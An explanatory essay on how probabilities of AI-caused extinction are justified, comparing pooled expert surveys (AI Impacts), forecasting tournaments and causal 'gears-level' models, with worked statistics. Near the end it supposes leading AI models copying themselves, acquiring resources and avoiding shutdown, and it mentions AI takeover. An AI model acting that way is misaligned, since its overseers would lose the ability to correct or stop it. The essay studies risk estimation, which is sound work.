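# How to justify a probability of AI catastrophe: pooling expert opinion or modelling the causes

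## What a claim such as "twenty percent" says

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. The term started as insiders' slang but had gone mainstream by the autumn of 2026, according to Harford (2026) in *The problem with P(doom)*. Published estimates vary so widely that it is fair to ask what could justify any one of them. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists Elon Musk at about 20% and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, calls any figure a wild guess and thinks a nuclear holocaust is much more likely.

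On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), backed him on the social network X. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that outthinks the most capable people. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* also reported that he rated the risk from existing models as low, which many retellings left out.

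That same day the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, about Hubinger's figure. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and 1% very foolish, then said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. In October he responded to a complaint by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the number had no scientific basis. In an interview retold in DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, Hinton said that he was not predicting anything, but wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. Nobody, he said, gets into a car after hearing that it has a 10% chance of rolling over. That is a reasonable use of a number, but it gives a listener little help in choosing between 10% and, say, 3% or 40%.

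### Four things a speaker has to fix

IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* presents the figures of Hinton, Hubinger, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as different probabilities for the same claim. The table lists them beside a forecast from Metaculus, a site that collects its users' predictions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives that forecast as of March 2026.

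| Source of the number | Figure | Event | Time span | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | above 10% | death of all humans | next decade | none reported |
| Hinton, October 2026 | 10–20% | human extinction | coming decades | none reported |
| Amodei | 10–25% | "civilizational catastrophe" | none reported | none reported |
| Yudkowsky | near certainty | death of everyone | none reported | labs build superhuman AI with present methods |
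| Metaculus users | about 3% | extinction or near-extinction through AI | by 2100 | none reported |

No two rows describe the same claim. The figures cannot agree or disagree until somebody fills in the gaps.

A probability of "doom" can refer to different events. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three. Extinction means that no human is left alive. Irreversible collapse means that people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity for a viable civilization. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost its influence over the long-term future and has no realistic way to regain it, though people may still live comfortably. Someone who gives 4% to extinction and another 8% to disempowerment without extinction can truthfully answer "four" or "twelve", depending on the question. News reports can mix the two outcomes. The headline of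 *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) refers to extinction, but the article quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano on an "irreversible loss of control". Many forecasting studies use another event, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. A probability of mass death is not a probability of permanent disaster, because humanity might recover from a plague that killed 800 million people, or lose control of its future without a single death.

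The time span is just as easily misreported, and the same 10% is a more alarming claim over a shorter period. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* has "this decade" in its summary and "within the next decade" in its text. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly but a few lines later restates his claim as a chance of destruction by 2030. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 1.05% a year, or roughly 4.4% by the end of 2030. The chance by 2030 is probably lower still, because Hubinger is worried about systems that do not exist yet, so more of the risk falls in the later years. Hinton has also shortened his own time span, from 30 to 50 years to 10 to 20, and now to perhaps ten or fewer, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *"AI教父"辛顿* (2026).

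Then there is the condition. Yudkowsky's near certainty applies *if* laboratories build superhuman AI with present methods. Hubinger's figure, as he phrased it, has no "if". The two kinds of number are connected by a standard identity:

P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(catastrophe | built) + P(not built) × P(catastrophe | not built)

where the upright bar means "given that". Suppose a person thinks it 40% likely that somebody builds superhuman AI within ten years, puts catastrophe at 50% if so, and at practically zero if not. Her unconditional probability is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. In an interview she might say "fifty" or "twenty" without changing her mind about anything.

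People most often leave out the last item, whether the number already allows for a response to the danger. The optimists in the L.A. Times article count on such a response. They argue that predicted disasters such as the Y2K computer bug mostly failed to arrive because people noticed the problem and fixed it. A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* inferred that some of the low forecasts must assume that governments will ban or curb the technology, so nobody can cite those forecasts as a reason for leaving it alone. Some researchers state the assumption in the question itself. A chart in Scribner's article shows experts' estimates of catastrophic harm from AI between 2025 and 2030 "under the current business path", with dangerous capabilities highest at 21.5%. That figure is close to Musk's twenty percent, but the two are hardly comparable, because the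 harm in the chart need not be permanent, the deadline is near and the estimate assumes that business continues as it is.

### Degrees of belief, and how to test them

Even with all four items settled, "20%" is still a subjective probability, a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. It is not a measured frequency, because no one has observed a hundred civilizations develop AI and counted how many died out. One way to define it is to say that a person whose probability is 20% considers the event exactly as likely as drawing a marked ball from an urn in which 20 of the 100 balls are marked. The rules of probability constrain how such beliefs fit together (extinction through AI cannot be more likely than extinction from all causes), but they barely restrict any single number.

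Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to publishing such numbers at all. He grants that they help technical people compare and update their beliefs, but he complains that the public hears an expert estimate when there are no data, no model and no field with a record of predicting such things. Dean Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, is friendlier to the people giving the numbers but concedes much of this. Valentine says that most probabilities people meet in daily life, such as rain forecasts or the risks quoted before surgery, come from some understood procedure. A client whose financial adviser put the risk of ruin at 0.05%, and later admitted to having guessed, would feel cheated even if the guess was sincere.

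Odds are often easier to work with than percentages. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p), so 20% is 1 to 4 and 10% is 1 to 9. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A person at 1 to 9 who sees something three times as probable if catastrophe is coming than if it is not moves to 3 to 9, or 25%. Odds also make it easier to see how strong the evidence must be to move from one probability to another. Going from 1% to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of 11, while going from 99% to Yampolskiy's 99.99%, a change of less than one percentage point, takes a ratio of 101.

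One standard for judging a forecaster's probabilities is calibration, which means that about a fifth of the events given a 20% probability should happen. Calibration alone is not a demanding standard, and forecasting contests commonly use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If it rains on two days out of ten and Ana forecasts 20% every day, her score is (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²)/10 = 0.16. Ben forecasts 70% on the two wet days and 10% on the rest, and scores (2 × 0.3² + 8 × 0.1²)/10 = 0.026. Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her score is worse because her forecasts do not distinguish wet days from dry ones.

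Suppose Ana gives a 20% probability to extinction within ten years and Ben gives 1%. If everyone is alive at the end, Ana scores 0.04 and Ben scores 0.0001, which is better. But Ana also thought survival was the most likely outcome. An onlooker who had trusted them equally should move only to about 55 to 45 in Ben's favour, since he gave survival a probability of 0.99 and she gave it 0.8. If everyone is dead, Ana's score is better, but no one is left to calculate it. In either case, the result comes too late to inform the decisions it was needed for. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for running forecasting tournaments, deals with slippery predictions by demanding an objective measure and a deadline. Hubinger's claim comes close to having both, but Harford points out that this remedy fails when the forecast is about everyone dying. Organisers can score Ana and Ben on other questions,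 which gives each forecaster a record but leaves this forecast untested.

### Two routes to a number

If the outcome cannot confirm the number, a researcher has to justify it by how it was produced. The researcher can survey specialists or convene a panel of forecasters, then pool their answers by a rule such as the median, which was 10% in the December 2024 survey that Hanania discusses. Or the researcher can derive the number from an account of how catastrophe or survival would come about. A good account of this kind is usually called a gears-level model.

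The expression comes from a post on the forum LessWrong. *Gears in understanding* (Valentine, 2017; not Dean Valentine) describes a closed box with one gear visible on the left and one on the right. Someone turns the left gear counterclockwise, and from outside, the right gear could turn either way. Joe looks inside and reports that it turns clockwise. His report is evidence, and the evidence is stronger if other people look and agree. Then an observer removes the lid and finds that the gears mesh so that the right one must turn counterclockwise. After that, the number of people who agree with Joe doesn't matter. Either they are wrong or the observer has misread the gears, and the way to find out is to examine the gears more closely.

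Valentine offers three tests for how far a model has this property, and one of his examples, adding 25 and 18, can illustrate all three. One pupil carries the 1 because the teacher said to, while another knows that 5 and 8 make one ten and three ones.

- **What follows if the model fails?** Both pupils count out 25 tokens and 18 tokens and get a total other than 43. The drilled pupil can conclude only that the method does not work for tokens. The other knows that somebody has miscounted or misadded.
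- **Could one part be different while the rest stayed true?** The drilled pupil can easily imagine that addition works without carrying. For the other this makes no sense.
- **Could you recover a part you had forgotten?** The drilled pupil is stuck. The other has a spare ten to put somewhere and reinvents carrying.

Having gears is a matter of degree, and Valentine insists that it is different from accuracy, since a tightly connected model can still be wrong. John Wentworth, who took up the idea in 2019, proposed a more compact test, quoted in the LessWrong glossary entry *gears level*. The test is whether the model makes falsifiable predictions about the inside of a system. The opposite of a model with gears is a black box, which relates inputs to outputs without describing what happens between them. An average of opinions is a black box in this sense, even if every contributor reasoned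 from a detailed model, because the averaging step contains nothing about AI.

A black-box method can work even when its users cannot explain why. *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* (Wentworth, 2019) gives the example of manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Indigenous South Americans prepared it by laborious steps whose purpose they could not necessarily explain. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa but left out the steps that seemed pointless, and people were slowly poisoned. Expert opinion may likewise be worth heeding even if the experts cannot say where it comes from. However, the manioc tradition had been tested over centuries, and opinions about AI extinction have had no such tests. Wentworth mainly argues that gears, the causes inside the black box, take a lot of work to find, often too much, but that knowledge of them stays useful when conditions change, whereas a black-box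 method has to be rebuilt. For example, chemists who know about the cyanide can check a recipe that nobody has ever tried. Since advanced AI would be a large change of conditions, this favours modelling the causes, provided that someone can actually find them.

### Having a number, explaining it, convincing a sceptic

Sienicki and Sienicki begin to model the causes by describing one illustrative path from a hazardous use or failure of AI, through large-scale spread and failed attempts to stop it, to a catastrophe from which humanity does not recover. Each step needs its own argument, and evidence for one is not evidence for the whole path. Blocking an essential step closes that path, though others may stay open. They offer much of an explanation but decline to give any probabilities. Hinton does give a number, and says openly that nobody knows how to work it out. Deriving a number from the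 explanation would require a probability for every step, and for steps without precedent those probabilities would again be judgments.

Convincing a sceptic is harder than either. Writing about policy, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) say in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that probabilities "carry no authority by themselves". A sceptic who doubts Joe learns nothing from hearing his answer again, or from hearing it from his friends. An explanation at least lets her say which step she rejects, and the two sides can then look for evidence about that step. She may remain unconvinced, and the number may still be right, as the drilled pupil's 43 is.

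In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) begins by specifying that he means extinction by AI, and admits that climate change had always worried him more. He knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI than about the climate. He took their disagreement as a reason to work through the question himself, a response between adopting their number and ignoring it.

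## Surveys of AI researchers

Most claims about what "the experts" think of AI and extinction are based on one series of surveys. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, led by Katja Grace. The surveys go to researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences, whether or not they have ever commented on risk, while the press tends to quote people known for their views on the danger.

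Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2022 they wrote to a random half of the people who had published at the NeurIPS and ICML conferences the year before, and 738 took part, a response rate of 17%. In 2023 they added four more publication venues, found email addresses for 20,066 authors and received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Participants received $50 for about 15 minutes' work.

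### The questions and the answers

Each participant was asked about extinction at two points in the survey. In one question, all participants were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

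Near the end of the survey, each person received one of three further questions at random. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked for the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI systems would cause this outcome. The third was the same as the first, but asked only about the next 100 years.

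| Question in the 2023 survey | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The four medians are similar, which suggests that the result does not depend on one particular phrasing. But the answers are not fully consistent. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause the disaster, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways combined. Yet its median was twice as high, and the same thing happened in 2022. Although no individual gave contradictory answers, since each saw only one version, respondents were randomly assigned to versions, so the groups' underlying opinions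 should have been much the same. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

The means have a similar problem. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 9% when respondents were asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists, while the mean for extinction or disempowerment was 16.2% without that assumption. Yet the assumption ought to raise the probability of disaster, unless people think that weaker AI is the greater danger, and "extremely bad" could cover more outcomes than extinction and disempowerment. Perhaps people assign a lower probability to the worst outcome when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes.

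### One set of answers, two headlines

The mean of 16.2% and the median of 5% come from the same 1,321 people. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalysed their answers and found that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. An answer can be at most five points below the median but up to 95 points above it, so the high answers pull the mean above the median.

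Ten hypothetical respondents are enough to reproduce the pattern. Suppose they answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70 percent. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.3%, with nearly three quarters of the mean coming from the last two people. If those two had answered 20 and 30 percent instead, the mean would drop to 9.3% and the median would stay the same. Unlike the median, which describes the researcher in the middle, the mean also depends on how worried the most worried researchers are.

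A journalist can therefore accurately report the result as "one in twenty", as "about one in six", or as nearly half of AI researchers seeing at least a 10% chance of disaster. In January 2024 most chose the median, one in twenty. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a wave of headlines saying that researchers see a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. That wording presents a wide range of opinion as a shared belief and leaves out disempowerment, which the question also covered. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a set of replies to critics from October 2025, Grace concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction. She has some evidence that the share is low, because several respondents wrote in about other disasters.

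### The December 2024 round

AI Impacts asked researchers the questions again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The median answer to the general question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

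Opinion probably didn't change much, even though the median doubled in fourteen months. In 2023, at least half of the people who answered the general question gave 5% or less, and 47% gave 10% or more, which leaves at most about 3% in between. People tend to choose round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. Across the three versions together, the share giving at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. The mean rose by about two points, which gives a better idea of how far opinion had moved.

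Even those two points may partly reflect a change in who answered. The response rate had fallen by a third, and the researchers who ran the survey think the sample contains too few people from the companies building the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews with twelve current and former employees of three such companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for the first two, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. These interviews cannot make up for the people missing from the survey, because Palisade Research, the nonprofit that made the series, found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not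 representative.

### Other groups, other numbers

Survey results depend heavily on who is asked. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and none was below 5%. Respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

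*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports even higher estimates from the audience of a public event on this risk at Harvard University. Before the event began, audience members answered a question adapted from the general version of AI Impacts' question.

| Who answered | How they came to take part | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2023 | published at one of six AI venues | 5% | 16.2% |
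| AI authors, December 2024 | published at one of six AI venues | 10% | 18.3% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | attended a summit on existential risk | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience | came to an event on AI risk | between 40% and 60% | 50.5% |

The more a group's existence depends on the subject of AI catastrophe, the higher its estimates. People may work on a danger because they have understood it, or they may have absorbed the beliefs of the field they joined, so this pattern does not make the higher estimates wrong. But "experts say 25%" and "experts say 5%" can both be accurate reports about different experts. Superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy on short-term questions, give far lower estimates than all four groups.

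Some surveys that people quote as estimates of this risk don't measure it. A 2026 study surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer, see the others' answers, and then answer again. Its threshold for catastrophe was, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Covid-19 killed several million people, and Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in losses.

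Other polls leave out probabilities. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news outlet Cybernews. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. These answers cannot be converted into a p(doom), because "very plausible" might mean 70% to one person and 15% to another, and a system can pose a major risk without killing anyone.

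The form of the question can also make AI researchers look less worried. When more than 4,000 of them were asked an open question about their concerns in another study, only 3% named existential risk as the main one, according to Portfolio. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results, since someone who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe in the long run may still worry more about deepfakes, which are already here. In the 2024 round, 83% thought that AI-assisted false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said the same about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

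### The people who did not answer

In 2023, 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take its survey. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that many AI researchers seem unconcerned about the risk, and that these researchers are the most likely to ignore the invitation.

Grace first replies that people who ignored the invitation could hardly have known the survey covered risk, because the email did not mention it. The email did name the team and link to earlier rounds, so a curious recipient could have found out. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything, but they could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Grace also calculates that the median would still be 5% if everyone who dropped out or skipped a question had been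 among the least worried.

People who never opened the survey may differ from those who answered it. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Neither gap seems to matter much, because industry and academia had the same median answer and seniority made little difference. People in Asia were also less likely to respond. Respondents who had studied there as undergraduates had a median of 10%, so more responses from Asia would probably raise the overall result.

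Citations and employers are only proxies for the opinions of the researchers who didn't take part, and a rough calculation shows how much those opinions could matter. On the question that everybody received, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If researchers with that view had been 1.4 times as likely to take part as everyone else, which is plausible, their true share among those invited would be just under half, and the true median would be below 5%. If researchers who gave at least 10% on the same question had been three times as likely to take part as the others, their share would fall from 47% to about 23%. A modest response bias could therefore move the median below 5%, but even a much larger one would leave a substantial minority who see a risk of 10% or more.

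In her best argument, Grace set aside everyone who had given the social impact of smarter-than-human machines more than a little thought. The remaining respondents had discussed it a few times at most, so they are very unlikely to have taken the survey out of passion for the subject. Their median was also 5%. This nearly rules out AI safety enthusiasts as the source of the result. The result could still be biased by the absence of researchers who find such surveys silly and delete them, though Grace doubts that there are many. Another weakness is that the respondents least open to the charge of bias had, by their own account, hardly thought about the question. Those who had thought about it a lot had a median of 9%, but they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

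### Wording and inattention

AI Impacts has tested the effects of wording in its own surveys, and some are large. In 2023 it asked half of the participants for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and the other half for the probability that it would be feasible by fixed dates. The 50% point was 17 years away with the first question and 34 with the second. The difference was even larger between the forecasts for automating all occupations (2116) and all tasks (2047), which are nearly the same achievement. Grace and her co-authors count these differences as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, including the averages.

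In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, found a much larger effect in an experiment on the public. It asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI. Some gave a percentage. Others first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's median was lower by a factor of several hundred thousand. For scale, 5% is 500,000 times as large as one in ten million.

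The comparison changed both the examples and the format, so it cannot show which caused the difference in answers. Both favor lower answers, because the examples suggest that rare disasters have tiny probabilities and the format makes tiny probabilities easy to write, whereas people filling in a percentage tend to think in whole numbers. The difference does suggest that many of these respondents had no particular number in mind before they answered.

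On the AI Impacts site, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that AI researchers also write "5%" when they mean something minuscule. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001% and wants to give a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which can hardly mean "practically never". Grace also knows of only one study that has found the effect, and thinks it is unclear whether the tiny answers are any more reliable than the large ones. Finally, people who have thought hard about the subject give somewhat higher estimates, even though they have presumably come across other improbable events.

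These replies work well against the idea that researchers believe the probability is tiny but misreport it, and less well if researchers have no specific probability in mind. A researcher may feel only that AI catastrophe is unlikely but not absurd. They might report that feeling as 5% on a percentage scale, or as one in a million after seeing a few examples about lightning, and neither answer would be a mistake. Researchers have more mathematical training than the public, so their answers may depend less on how the question is asked. A survey could test this by giving a random half of them the "1 in X" version.

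The milestone questions give a rough measure of carelessness. About 200 of the 2,752 people who answered them (7%) gave an impossible set of answers, in which an event became less likely to have happened as time went on, and the team discarded those answers. The extinction questions have no such check, because any number from 0 to 100 is a possible answer. If 7% of respondents typed a number at random, they would account for about 3.5 of the 16.2 percentage points in the mean, since random numbers between 0 and 100 average 50. They would hardly change the median, which is a good reason to prefer it when some people are not paying attention.

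### What the answers are evidence of

The surveys are good evidence of what people who publish on AI say when asked. A large share of them say that the risk of extinction or something comparable is at least several percent. This finding matters because it contradicts a common claim that could reassure the public, that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously. Grace has never put much weight on the exact figure. When the 2023 results came out, she said that a general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" was more telling than the percentage, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*. She also points out that governments rely on guesses about the future whether they speed up a technology or regulate it, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever is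 in charge.

The researchers may not know the answer. They are experts in building AI, but Grace and colleagues say that this does not make them experts in forecasting, or in the politics and economics that will help decide the outcome. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts have no track record in predicting AI of this kind, which makes it hard to calibrate them. Surveying more people helps only in part, because averaging cancels errors that point in different directions but not errors caused by the wording of the questions or by a mistake the whole profession shares.

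Agreement among respondents would not settle the probability either, because they may be drawing on the same sources. In November 2026 Kauk put the general question to 241 AI language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. The models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Kauk thinks the answers probably repeat what was in the training data, including published polls. If so, they add little to what a reader could already learn from the polls. Human respondents can read the polls too, and the AI Impacts invitation links to earlier rounds.

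A survey should change someone's estimate of the risk only to the extent that respondents would have answered differently if the risk were different. There is some reason to doubt that they would have. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, in the summer of 2022, and in the autumn of 2023, after the arrival of ChatGPT. Between the last two surveys, respondents moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence 13 years earlier, and their mean probability for the worst outcome fell from 14% to 9%. Perhaps the news of those years was, on balance, neutral or even good. Or perhaps 5% is what sensible people write for something they think unlikely but cannot rule out, and they would have written it whether the true risk was 1% or 30%. More answers of the same kind will not show which explanation is right. It would help to know how accurately the same people forecast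 questions that have since been settled.

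## Forecasting panels and their track record

A forecasting panel, unlike a survey, can supply a record of how well the same people forecast other things. The organisers select the participants, often for past accuracy, rather than accepting whoever responds to an email. Participants write down their reasons, read other people's, argue, and revise their numbers. Alongside the question about 2100, they forecast many events with near deadlines, so some of their forecasts can be scored within a few years, and prizes encourage effort. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys did none of this and spent about 15 minutes on their answers.

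Many panels include superforecasters, most of whom earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The tournament's questions were about geopolitics and could be settled within months or a few years.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists, 32 of whom worked on AI and the rest on biological, nuclear, climate or general long-run risks. The 172 questions ranged from the price of hydrogen in 2024 to human extinction by 2100. Participants worked in four stages, alone at first and later in teams that mixed specialists and superforecasters.

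The work was heavy, and 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The specialists who stayed were probably unusually committed to the subject. About 42% of them had been to a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long treated AI as a major danger.

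*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the tournament's median forecasts for AI. A global catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event caused by AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' probability of AI catastrophe is nearly six times the superforecasters', and their probability of extinction from AI is eight times as high. Experts also gave higher probabilities of extinction from nuclear and biological causes, but the gap was much wider for AI. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, also cites figures of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. Those are forecasts of extinction from any cause,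 although at one point he describes them as forecasts about AI.

The tournament's name refers to persuasion because the organisers wanted to see whether the two sides could convince each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion, even with incentives to share the best arguments.

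Some participants blamed the discussion itself. Damien Laird wrote that his team posted fewer comments over the months. Peter McCluskey, who thought people were underrating AI, admitted he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people could consider recent progress hype, and had come unprepared to argue with them. He also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were meeting the arguments about AI extinction for the first time, while also working on a dozen other questions.

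### Paying for answers that nobody can check

No organiser can pay a prize for correctly predicting extinction. According to Alexander (2023) in *The extinction tournament*, the organisers therefore offered most of the prize money for arguments that persuaded others, accurate forecasts of intermediate events such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange, and good guesses of what other people would answer.

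*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for topics that are hard to score objectively. The organisers ask a forecaster to predict the median answer of a group of other capable forecasters, and reward her for coming close. She cannot see their answers, but if she believes that they are trying hard to find the truth and have the same evidence as she does, her best guess at their median is her own honest estimate. The organisers learn the median as soon as the tournament closes, so they can score forecasts about 2100 without waiting until then.

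Reciprocal scoring depends on that belief about the others. A forecaster who privately thinks the risk is 20%, but expects the superforecasters to say 1%, can expect her best score on the prediction by writing 1%. A good score would show that she knows her colleagues well. If the whole group shares a mistake, the method rewards people for predicting it.

### Bringing the two sides together

Partly to test the complaints about poor discussion, the institute ran a follow-up as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree have to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. It lasted eight weeks in April and May 2023 and had 22 participants. The 11 "sceptical" participants had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. Nine of them were superforecasters. The 11 "concerned"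 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, had recommended many of the concerned group. Because the organisers chose the groups for their disagreement, the size of the gap between them is not evidence of how much experts and forecasters differ in general.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as extinction, or a collapse in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Permanent disempowerment alone does not count, so one concerned participant lowered their forecast during the project after coming to think that an AI takeover without such a collapse was more likely.

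| Median forecast | At the start | At the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics put in a median of 80 hours and the concerned group 31. Their forecasts moved only slightly, and the debates had little to do with it. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

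Rosenberg and colleagues think that misunderstanding was not the main obstacle, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out an omission. When the sceptics summarised the case for concern, they left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that *survival* requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own leading argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Anyone who starts from one of these arguments will ask the other side to prove every step.

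### What would change their minds by 2030

Participants and organisers collected about 250 ideas for near-term events that might shift the forecasts, and turned the most promising into questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened. A question is informative if its event is reasonably likely and would change the forecast a lot.

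The disagreement was expected to shrink most if METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group found that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off when operating in the wild. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of two participants, under the pseudonyms Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
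|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if it happens | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it does not happen | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

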